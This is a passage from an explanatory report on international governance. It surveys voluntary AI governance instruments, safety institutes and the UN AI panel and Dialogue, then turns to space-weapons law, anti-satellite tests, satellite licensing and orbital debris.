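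China accepted UNESCO's wording on surveillance while operating one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras, and UNESCO cannot make it comply. The United States was not a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for AI that is fair, transparent, robust and safe, that respects human rights, and that has someone accountable for it. In 2019 the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, so China and Russia have accepted a version too.

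The best evidence that these standards changed anything is that, after the OECD revised its definition of an "AI system" in 2023, the EU's legislators and the Council of Europe's negotiators both adopted very similar wording. A company that has worked out whether its software counts as AI under one law can usually rely on the answer under the other. UNESCO has also helped dozens of governments assess how prepared they are to regulate AI, and some have used the results in national strategies.

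There is much less evidence about companies' behaviour. Many governments have written AI policies since 2019, but some would have done so anyway, and the number of policies doesn't show whether anyone built a fairer or safer product.

### What companies report and promise

The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and by October they had agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing models before release and publishing their limitations. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code. The OECD published the first reports, from about twenty organisations, that April.

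Nobody audits the answers that companies give under the G7's Hiroshima process. Outsiders can still use them to compare companies and ask why one skipped a question, but a company with something to hide can describe its practices vaguely or stay out of the scheme. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the G7 updated the scheme in May 2026, but that the texts its leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention the Hiroshima process. The leaders were still interested in AI, and France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to a working lunch with them.

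A separate series of summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework that set out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would respond as a model approached them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its limits.

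About a dozen companies had published frameworks by early 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had theirs before the Seoul summit, but others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs afterwards, so the summit deadline probably had some effect. However, the companies set their own limits and can revise them. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and publishing safety details only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and no body existed to decide who was right.

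The later summits focused less on catastrophic risk. China signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to. India called the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit and devoted much of it to development and access.

### Safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two after the Bletchley summit, and an international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have tested models together, for example to find out whether safeguards that work in English also work in other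 languages.

Most institutes test a new model only if the developer lets them. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A presidential order of June 2026 created another voluntary arrangement, under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order does not specify what officials should do with this access beyond deciding whether a model belongs in a special category of frontier models, and the connection to the Center's testing is unclear.

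The EU's AI Office is the clearest exception, because it can order an evaluation and fine a developer that obstructs it. But many of the institutes' recent findings came from voluntary access, and a developer may show more to testers it trusts than to a regulator that can fine it. However, governments most need access when a company is in a hurry or a test is going badly, and companies can withdraw voluntary access at those times.

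### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its members summarise research on AI outside the military field, much as the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, does for global warming. The Secretary-General nominated forty experts from more than 2,600 candidates, with no more than two from any country or employer. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

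The IPCC takes six or seven years over each round of reports, and governments approve its summaries line by line. The AI panel finished its first report in three months, and governments had no say over the text. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written by a negotiator for the developing countries, reports that those countries had wanted governments to guide the panel and to have more influence over nominations, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. Governments that approve a text find it harder to dismiss later, so the AI panel gave up some authority in return for speed and independence. That was probably the better choice, because AI is changing so quickly that a report that took six years would describe systems no longer in use.

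The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 1 July 2026, warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence but may be too late to act once it is clear. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

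Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but also lets each draw whatever conclusion it likes.

Critics have questioned the panel's independence. Four of its forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), a September investigation for the British news site Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it was assessing, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

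Some overlap is hard to avoid. Companies pay for much of the research on frontier AI and employ many of the people who understand it best, so a panel without them might miss important evidence. Ties to donors are not evidence that anyone changed a finding, and the report's main conclusions do not flatter the industry. Still, clearer rules would strengthen the panel's position. Governments could not agree on detailed working methods, so the founding resolution does not say how the panel should decide its own procedures, whereas the IPCC's member states adopt rules on conflicts of interest. Detailed public declarations of interests, and a rule keeping members out of sections about their own employers or funders, would answer much of the criticism without excluding anyone from the panel.

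### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The same UN resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. More than sixty ministers came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

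The participants did not negotiate an agreement. The two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September in which they observed four areas of emerging convergence. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them:

- AI holds great promise for development but has wide-ranging effects, so countries must weigh the risks and build capacity as well as gain access.
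- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to these points, and none includes instructions for companies. The chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

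In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars looked for common ground in the delegations' statements. They found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law, while the statements by Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries) did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. They also found very little in the statements about where governments could deal with AI that threatens peace or security. They see universal access to AI as the theme most likely to lead to real commitments.

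Many governments came to the meeting seeking access to AI. More than 1,500 written submissions arrived beforehand, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A government whose country has few data centres and engineers has good reason to worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. But this priority makes it harder for the Dialogue to produce rules for frontier developers, because most member countries have no such developers.

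The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task is more demanding than their predecessors' because they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas, in time for a UN review of digital cooperation in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The current mandate doesn't provide for a third meeting. The centre, part of New York University, argues in an earlier article, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), that the Dialogue has legitimacy because every country can take part, but that this also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all countries will accept.

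### China's new organisation and the American alternative

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam signed two weeks later, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

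The organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims are international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and Chinese officials stress practical help for developing countries. These aims do not impose safety duties on companies. Experts at a July meeting, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, noted that no Western and few African countries had signed, and described the project as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Some suggested that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt, than through diplomacy. That help depends on companies continuing to release them.

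The United States rejects global governance of AI in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United States did send a working-level official to the Geneva Dialogue, but she spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

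The United States prefers coalitions of its own choosing. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. Ten partners, including the EU and Germany, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. Several experts at the July meeting wondered what Pax Silica could offer without a public plan. They also worried that it and China's organisation would together push countries into two camps, although Kazakhstan has joined both.

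The US and Chinese governments are both willing to compel AI companies, but they want to keep that power in national hands. In 2026 the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and many Pax Silica partners then wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. China has binding rules for AI services at home. The two governments' preference counts for more than anyone else's because of their countries' share of AI computing power. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

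### Who takes part

Chesterman cites a 2024 UN count of which countries had joined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the talks on the Council of Europe convention, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The G7 members had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, had joined none.

The count slightly exaggerates the exclusion. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have been party to all of them. The count also left out the UNESCO Recommendation, which nearly every country had adopted. Still, the 118 countries make up well over half of the UN's members, and they had no part in writing rules that their citizens and companies may end up following.

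Many more countries now take part in the discussion. At least 163 sent delegations to Geneva, many of the founding members of China's organisation are developing countries, and countries as far away as Uruguay have signed the Council of Europe convention. But a government can attend a meeting without accepting any duty or gaining any influence over a developer, and no binding AI instrument is in force worldwide.

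### Are voluntary arrangements worth having?

The United States argues that governments can apply and revise voluntary rules on autonomous weapons faster than a treaty. The evidence for this argument is stronger in civilian AI. The G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code in about five months and revised its reporting scheme a little over a year after opening it. Negotiations on the Council of Europe convention began in 2022, and it is still not in force. A treaty written in 2023 might also have made poor safety tests compulsory, because nobody yet knows which tests work best.

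Voluntary promises can also prepare the way for law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to have the kind of safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul and to report serious incidents. Legislators could write it fairly quickly because several companies had already shown that such frameworks were feasible.

Shared evidence may influence governments that would never accept foreign inspections. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants at the July meeting noted that Chinese AI law contains risk categories from the international scientific reports on AI safety, which began at Bletchley. It helps if Chinese and US officials mean the same thing by "loss of control", even if their governments may not agree on a treaty.

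Critics reply that voluntary schemes work best on the companies that need them least. A careless developer saves money and releases its model before a careful one that bears the cost of publishing its tests. Participants in the July meeting complained that outsiders see little of how even the leading laboratories manage risks internally, beyond what those laboratories publish. Governments can also use a voluntary code as an excuse not to pass a law, and companies may support the code for that reason.

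Both sides are partly right, because the value of a voluntary instrument depends largely on what governments do with it afterwards. The OECD's definition and the Seoul frameworks had their clearest effects once legislators in the EU and California had made them law. The UNESCO text on mass surveillance has had no comparable follow-up in China. Voluntary instruments are a reasonable way to find out what a rule should contain, but they are poorly suited to restraining a company or government that has decided not to cooperate.

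## Does space law keep weapons out of orbit?

Space law bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones. The United States disclosed in September 2026 that it already operates weapons in orbit, and American officials say China fired a weapon from a satellite the following month. Neither country necessarily broke a treaty. The UN General Assembly has discussed an arms race in space every year since the 1980s, but governments still disagree about what a ban should cover and how to check compliance.

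### What Article IV forbids

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, installing them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way. It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes. States may not build military bases there, hold manoeuvres or test weapons of any type, though they may send soldiers to do research.

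The second ban covers every kind of weapon, but it applies only on celestial bodies, not in the space between them where satellites fly. A state may therefore put a gun or a conventional missile in orbit. It may also build ground-launched missiles that hit satellites, because it never places these in orbit. Long-range nuclear missiles are lawful for the same reason, although they pass through space. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union developed a missile that would have put its warhead into orbit and brought it down before it completed a circuit. The US government decided that this did not violate the treaty. Article IV doesn't mention jamming a satellite's radio signals or flying close to another state's satellite.

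Other rules restrict what a state may do with these weapons. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force applies in space, so destroying another country's satellite in peacetime would normally be unlawful. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to have "due regard" for one another's interests and to consult before an activity that could cause harmful interference. Project Ploughshares' *Statement to the UN GGE on PAROS* also cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear explosions in space. Radiation from an American nuclear test in July 1962 had damaged several satellites, including Telstar 1, which was launched the day after the explosion. An opinion piece, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Revives Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapons Concerns* (2026), warns that today's large groups of satellites could be damaged in the same way.

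All the major space powers have joined the Outer Space Treaty. Iran, which launches its own satellites, has signed but not ratified it. In August 2026 the EU urged countries that have not joined to do so "without further delay", according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* (2026).

### The 2024 veto

No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since the Outer Space Treaty took effect. But in February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry one, which Russia denied. Detonating one in orbit would damage satellites over a wide area, including those of Russia and China.

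The United States and Japan proposed a draft resolution to the UN Security Council that April. It affirmed the duty in Article IV and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. This call went further than Article IV, which bans placing such weapons in space but not building them on the ground. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft. Russia argued that the Council should deal with all weapons in space, not only weapons of mass destruction. An amendment to that effect, which China supported, had failed with seven votes for and seven against. A separate Russian resolution failed by the same vote in May.

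Russia's argument has some merit, since the American draft did not cover conventional weapons. But Russia could have voted for the draft and still pressed for a wider text. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty still binds Russia despite the veto. The treaty provides for visits to stations on the Moon but not for inspections of satellites, so other governments must rely on their own intelligence to judge whether Russia is complying.

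### Why a space weapon is hard to define

Some satellites can use the same equipment to repair or disable others. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the example of a robotic arm for removing debris, which could also damage a rival's spacecraft. Satellites that can tow others raise the same problem. In 2022 the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of the way.

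A treaty that defined weapons by what they can do would ban many repair satellites. If it defined them by their purpose instead, a state could call nearly anything a repair satellite, and nobody could disprove the claim until the satellite attacked. The same problem applies to equipment on Earth. In 2008 the United States destroyed one of its own satellites with a ship-launched missile-defence interceptor after changing the software.

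Close approaches between satellites cause particular suspicion. According to Raju, no explicit rule requires a state to announce one or to keep a minimum distance. In March 2025 American officials accused China of practising "dogfighting" in space after five Chinese spacecraft manoeuvred near one another. Raju considers the term misleading, because all five belonged to China and nothing about the exercise showed preparation for combat. The United States also carried out close approaches that year, with a British satellite in September and a French one in December, both with the partner's agreement. A rule requiring notice and consent would separate such cases from hostile ones without anyone having to decide which satellites are weapons.

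### Destructive tests and the American pledge

Four states have destroyed their own satellites in direct-ascent tests, which use missiles launched from Earth. The table lists the tests since 2007. The United States also conducted one in 1985.

| Test | Approximate altitude | Fragments large enough to track | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 | Most stayed in orbit for well over a decade |
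| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | About 170 | Gone within two years |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | About 130 | Gone within about three years |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 | Most fell back within a few years |

How long fragments stay in orbit depends mostly on altitude, because thin air at lower heights gradually drags them down. After the Russian test, the crew of the International Space Station, which included two Russians, took shelter in their docked capsules in case debris hit the station. None of these tests violated Article IV. A state whose satellite was hit by a fragment could claim damages only if it proved fault.

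In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. That December the General Assembly called on other states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against and India abstained. By the end of 2023 about 37 states had made the same commitment, including every EU member, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Of the four states that have destroyed a satellite this way, only the United States has made the pledge.

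The pledge is narrow. It permits a state to own such missiles, test them by aiming at an empty point in space, and even use them in war, and it does not cover weapons fired from other satellites. Russia and China objected that the United States had given up tests it no longer needed, because it had already shown its missiles work. That is probably true, but a test that leaves debris in orbit for decades harms everyone, so renouncing such tests helps whatever the state's motives.

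No destructive anti-satellite test has been reported since 2021. It is too early to credit the pledge against such tests, because eleven years passed between the American test of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019, when no pledge existed.

### A treaty on weapons or rules on behaviour

Russia and China proposed a treaty in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Its parties would promise not to place weapons in outer space and not to use or threaten force against one another's space objects. It defines a weapon as a space object produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt things in space, in the air or on the ground. An object counts as "placed" in space if it completes at least one orbit, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or is permanently located in space.

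The United States calls the draft "fundamentally flawed". According to Raju, its main objections are that the draft defines weapons inadequately, ignores many of the threats to satellites, and lacks strong means of verification. The most obvious omission is ground-based missiles. Under the draft, China and Russia could keep building and testing the kind of weapon they used in 2007 and 2021, although they could not fire it at another party's satellite. The draft leaves verification to a possible later protocol. Its sponsors have argued that checking satellites would be technically difficult and expensive, and that states should agree on the ban first.

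Verification would be difficult. Inspectors would need to examine satellites before launch, when their owners most want to protect military secrets, and a weapon hidden inside an ordinary satellite might look harmless from the ground. This difficulty is also an argument against a treaty whose main promise nobody could check, because a government that suspected cheating would have reason to build its own weapons anyway.

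The United Kingdom and other Western governments have preferred to begin with rules on behaviour, such as not deliberately creating debris and not approaching another state's satellite without warning. Radar and telescopes can track both, so other governments could usually detect a breach. Such rules also work whether or not the satellite involved is officially a weapon.

Russia and China object that "responsible behaviour" is subjective and that the states with the best surveillance networks would judge everyone else. They also point out that voluntary rules leave a state free to put weapons in orbit as long as it operates them responsibly. This last objection has become much stronger since the United States announced plans for missile interceptors in orbit.

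Each side's preferred rules thus restrain its rivals more than itself. The draft treaty would stop American interceptors but leave Russian and Chinese ground-based missiles in place, while the American pledge covers those missiles but not the interceptors. Both proposals could still be useful, but this imbalance makes a bargain that combines them more plausible than the adoption of either alone. The EU now says it wants behavioural norms alongside future binding agreements, and Raju notes that the two approaches do not contradict each other.

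The American position has hardened, however. In late 2025 the United States and Israel were the only states to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The United States said it voted no because the resolution mentioned the Russian and Chinese draft, which it called a failure.

### Weapons now in orbit

Golden Dome is President Trump's planned missile defence for the United States. Its most contentious part, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), is a layer of satellites designed to ram ballistic missiles during the few minutes when their engines are still burning. A satellite in low orbit can't hover over a launch site, so the United States would need a very large number of interceptors to have a few within reach at any moment. No such constellation exists yet, but defence companies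 are competing to build one (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026). The Pentagon will spend up to $3.2 billion on prototypes, and the first are due in orbit in 2027, the Polish technology site Spider's Web reported in *Amerykanie wyślą broń na orbitę. Gwiezdne wojny to już nie science fiction* (2026).

Trump put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion, while independent estimates that Raju cites range from $161 billion to $542 billion. Many experts doubt that the interceptors would work reliably. Even a poor missile defence could threaten satellites, because a satellite follows a predictable path and is easier to hit than an accelerating missile. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying interceptors in space. China was never a party to it, and the United States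 withdrew in 2002.

China and Russia condemned Golden Dome in a joint statement in May 2025. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a narrower purpose for the system than the original plan, which was to stop missiles from any adversary. A smaller shield would threaten Russia's and China's nuclear deterrents less, but neither country can be sure that it would stay small.

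In September 2026, the US Space Force announced that it already had weapons in orbit and said they were for deterrence (Dinner, 2026, *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*). Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in December that the United States had also tested weapons in space, but would not say what kind. He argued that the country had long held back in the hope that others would too, and that after decades of Chinese tests it would be irresponsible not to prepare.

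In the October test, China tried to shoot down a missile launched from the ground with a weapon fired from a satellite, according to anonymous sources quoted by Reuters. Two of them said the test left no dangerous debris field, Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*. Nobody outside the Chinese and American governments knows whether the weapon hit anything. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, confirmed on 5 December that China had used a weapon from space. He suggested that the ground launch was meant to hide the test, which leaves some doubt about whether the missile was a target, as Altman (2026) points out in *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander*.

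The October test may be the first attempt to intercept a missile from orbit. Paparo called it the first use of a weapon from space, but that depends on what counts as one. The Soviet Union fired a cannon from a space station in 1975, and the United States accused Russia in 2020 of releasing a projectile from a satellite.

China has spent eighteen years promoting a treaty that would, on its face, ban the weapon it reportedly tested. China could argue in its defence that no such treaty is in force and that the United States refused to negotiate one. It can't easily present the weapon as a response to the American disclosure in September, because Shiyan-33, the satellite thought to have fired it, was photographed in orbit on 23 August. The weapon may instead have been a response to Golden Dome.

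Less is known about Russia's current programme. Apart from the alleged nuclear weapon, the United States said in May 2024 that Russia had launched a satellite that could probably attack others into the same orbit as an American government satellite. In August 2026 Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that the risk of armed confrontation in space was no longer hypothetical (RIA Novosti, *Гатилов*, 2026).

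Some of the governments that promote rules on behaviour in space are also arming. The United Kingdom was once the only permanent member of the Security Council not actively seeking anti-satellite weapons, but its 2025 defence review recommended investing in them, on the ground and in orbit. France wants to be able to disrupt or even "neutralise" an adversary's capabilities in space. Apart from Canada, whose defence minister said it should join Golden Dome, no American ally took a public position on the project in 2025. Their silence makes it harder for them to persuade other countries that the rules they propose would apply to friends as well as rivals.

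### The UN working group

A UN working group on responsible behaviour in space ended in August 2023 without an agreed report. Later that year the General Assembly created two successors, one to continue that work and another to pursue a binding treaty. Brazil and Egypt then led an effort to merge them, so that supporters of both approaches would have to negotiate together. The merged group meets in Geneva for two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, according to UNODA.

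At the group's first session, in April 2025, delegates could not agree on an agenda or on whether to admit outside organisations, and they held part of the meeting in private. *Open in Name Only* (West, 2025), by a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, reports that many states wanted to start on the substance but Russia kept raising procedural objections. In July the group adopted an agenda by consensus and agreed to admit outside organisations if no state objected. West and a co-author called this cautious progress but criticised the delegates' silence on key threats.

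The group next met a year later, at its third session from 6 to 10 July 2026, when it finally had concrete texts to consider. Pakistan proposed wording for a treaty's basic obligations and for voluntary norms, covering issues from the use of force to uncoordinated close approaches. Canada explored turning the emerging norm against destructive direct-ascent tests into binding law. VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026), an event summary from a disarmament centre in Vienna, describes both papers. Canada's idea is promising because everyone can see the debris from a breach, and a state could accept it without revealing what its satellites carry. But China, Russia and India would still have to accept limits they have so far declined.

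Russia promoted a political promise not to be the first to place weapons in space that same week, at an event the United Nations listed as *No First Placement of Weapons in Outer Space* (2026). Two months later, the United States announced that it had weapons there. States that made the promise can now argue that another state placed weapons in space first.

The group reached the halfway point with its fourth session, from 23 to 27 November. By then, two years of talks had produced "arguably very little", according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which summarises a report by the trade publication Breaking Defense. West told Breaking Defense that the rival powers seemed to be living in two different worlds.

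The group has four sessions left, and its recommendations are due in mid-2028. In *A Results-Oriented and Form-Flexible Approach to PAROS*, a paper funded by the British foreign ministry, Reitmann (2025) favours letting states work on what a rule should achieve before they decide whether it should be binding. That would postpone the oldest dispute in these talks, but not the question of interceptors. If the Pentagon keeps to its schedule, the first prototypes will reach orbit a year before the group reports, and the United States will have more to give up in any agreement that bans them.

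## Who decides how many satellites go up, and who keeps orbits usable?

Each government decides how many satellites its own companies may launch, and no international body limits the total. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites. *SpaceX's million-satellite plan sparks fears of collisions in space* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that about 16,000 satellites orbit the Earth now, up from roughly 5,000 in 2019. Keeping orbits usable depends mostly on national licence conditions, voluntary guidelines and cooperation between operators.

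### From application to orbit

A company first needs authorisation from its own government, as the Outer Space Treaty requires. In the United States, the FCC licenses satellites because they use radio, and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches. In January 2026, SpaceX applied to put a constellation of data centres, which it calls Starmind, at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km. The FCC had to ask which orbits the company meant to use. The licence covers six orbital shells (narrow bands of altitude) between 500 and 1,002 km.

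The FCC approved Elon Musk's plan for one million orbital data centers, rejecting petitions from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. It ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). The astronomers object that no other licensing agency can consider these effects either.

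The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for altitudes below 600 km, but nearly all the satellites in the company's layout would fly higher (Canales, *Starmind*, 2026). SpaceX will presumably need approval for a further plan before it can fill the higher orbits. The FCC had also been cautious in January about Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, approving 7,500 more second-generation satellites but deferring a decision on 14,988 others, including those meant for orbits above 600 km (Advanced Television, *FCC approves extra 7,500 Starlink satellites*, 2026). One of its reasons was that the new design was largely unproven in orbit (Outlook Business, *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites*).

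The company's government also files the planned radio frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Priority depends on the date the ITU receives the filing. *Spectrum Sharing Among Broadband LEO Mega-Constellations* (Roberts, 2026) explains that an operator that files later must negotiate with earlier ones or avoid causing them harmful interference. This gives companies a reason to file early for satellites they may never build. In 2021, for example, Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites on behalf of the start-up E-Space.

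To discourage such filings, the ITU now sets deadlines. After an initial period for bringing the frequencies into use, an operator must launch 10 per cent of its constellation within two years, half within five and all of it within seven, or lose its rights to the rest. The deadlines stop companies from hoarding frequencies they don't use, but also reward those that launch satellites fastest.

The ITU has no power to refuse a constellation on the grounds that an orbit is too crowded. The closest it comes to allocating orbital positions is in geostationary orbit, almost 36,000 km above the equator, where satellites stay over one point on the ground and need spacing to avoid interference. Low orbits have no such positions. Orbital data centres also need less from the ITU than internet satellites. According to an FCC notice, SpaceX's Starmind data centres will rely mainly on laser links between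 satellites, which the ITU's radio rules don't cover, and SpaceX asked that any radio use be without protection from interference.

After a launch, the 1975 Registration Convention requires the launching state to tell the UN the satellite's name or number, its launch date and place, its basic orbit and its general function. The UN records this information but doesn't approve the satellite or its launch.

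Other governments therefore have little influence over a licence that affects them. Starmind's first satellites will fly just below Canadian ones, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026). Canada can comment to the FCC or request consultations under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, but it has no vote on the licence.

### Does filling an orbit amount to owning it?

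Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids national appropriation of outer space "by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation ...". In 1976 eight equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory, and other governments rejected the claim. Article II is harder to apply to a company that fills an orbital shell, because the company doesn't claim to own anything.

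Some lawyers argue that a large constellation can amount to appropriation, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty covers use and occupation as well as formal claims. If a constellation leaves no safe room for anyone else, and its operator keeps replacing old satellites, the exclusion could last for decades. The operator's government licensed the constellation, so the appropriation is arguably national. Excluding others would also conflict with Article I, under which all states may use space freely.

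The opposing argument is that Article I protects this kind of use. A satellite passes through any given point in a fraction of a second, its licence expires, and its operator has no legal right to keep a rival out of the shell. If long use counted as appropriation, countries with geostationary satellites would have been breaking the treaty for decades, yet they have treated one another's satellites as lawful.

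State practice favours this second view. However, the freedom to enter a shell is of little use to a latecomer that can't do so safely, so the latecomer might do better to rely on the duty of due regard in Article IX. It would then have to show how many satellites the shell can hold.

### Debris and runaway collisions

The European Space Agency (ESA) estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than a centimetre were in orbit, most of them too small to track. At 7.5 km per second, a typical impact speed, a one-kilogram fragment carries as much energy as nearly seven kilograms of TNT. Fragments from the 2009 Iridium–Cosmos collision spread across altitudes from 200 to 1,700 km, according to *Space Sustainability* (2026).

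In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described how collisions in orbit could become self-sustaining, a process now known as Kessler syndrome. Suppose a satellite breaks up into 112 fragments, each heavy enough to destroy another satellite. If, on average, more than one of them hits a satellite before falling out of orbit, each breakup causes more than one other and the debris keeps growing, whereas with an average below one the chain of collisions dies out.

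For satellites that cannot dodge, the critical number in a band of altitude is roughly

N = 4πr²D ÷ (112 × V × σ)

where r is the distance from the Earth's centre, D the speed at which drag lowers the fragments, V the impact speed and σ the area within which a fragment and a satellite collide. Larger satellites lower the critical number because they are easier to hit. So does a higher orbit, where fragments take longer to fall. The process can take decades or centuries, so an orbit could pass its critical number long before its users noticed much change.

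In 1999, the number of satellites and other large objects exceeded the critical number near 900 and 1,400 km. By March 2025, it exceeded the critical number at altitudes from 520 to 1,000 km. Both calculations assumed that no satellite could move to avoid a collision. That was probably too pessimistic for 2025, when thousands of the objects were Starlink satellites that could do so. Still, ESA has warned that debris would keep increasing even if all launches stopped.

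### How large is too large?

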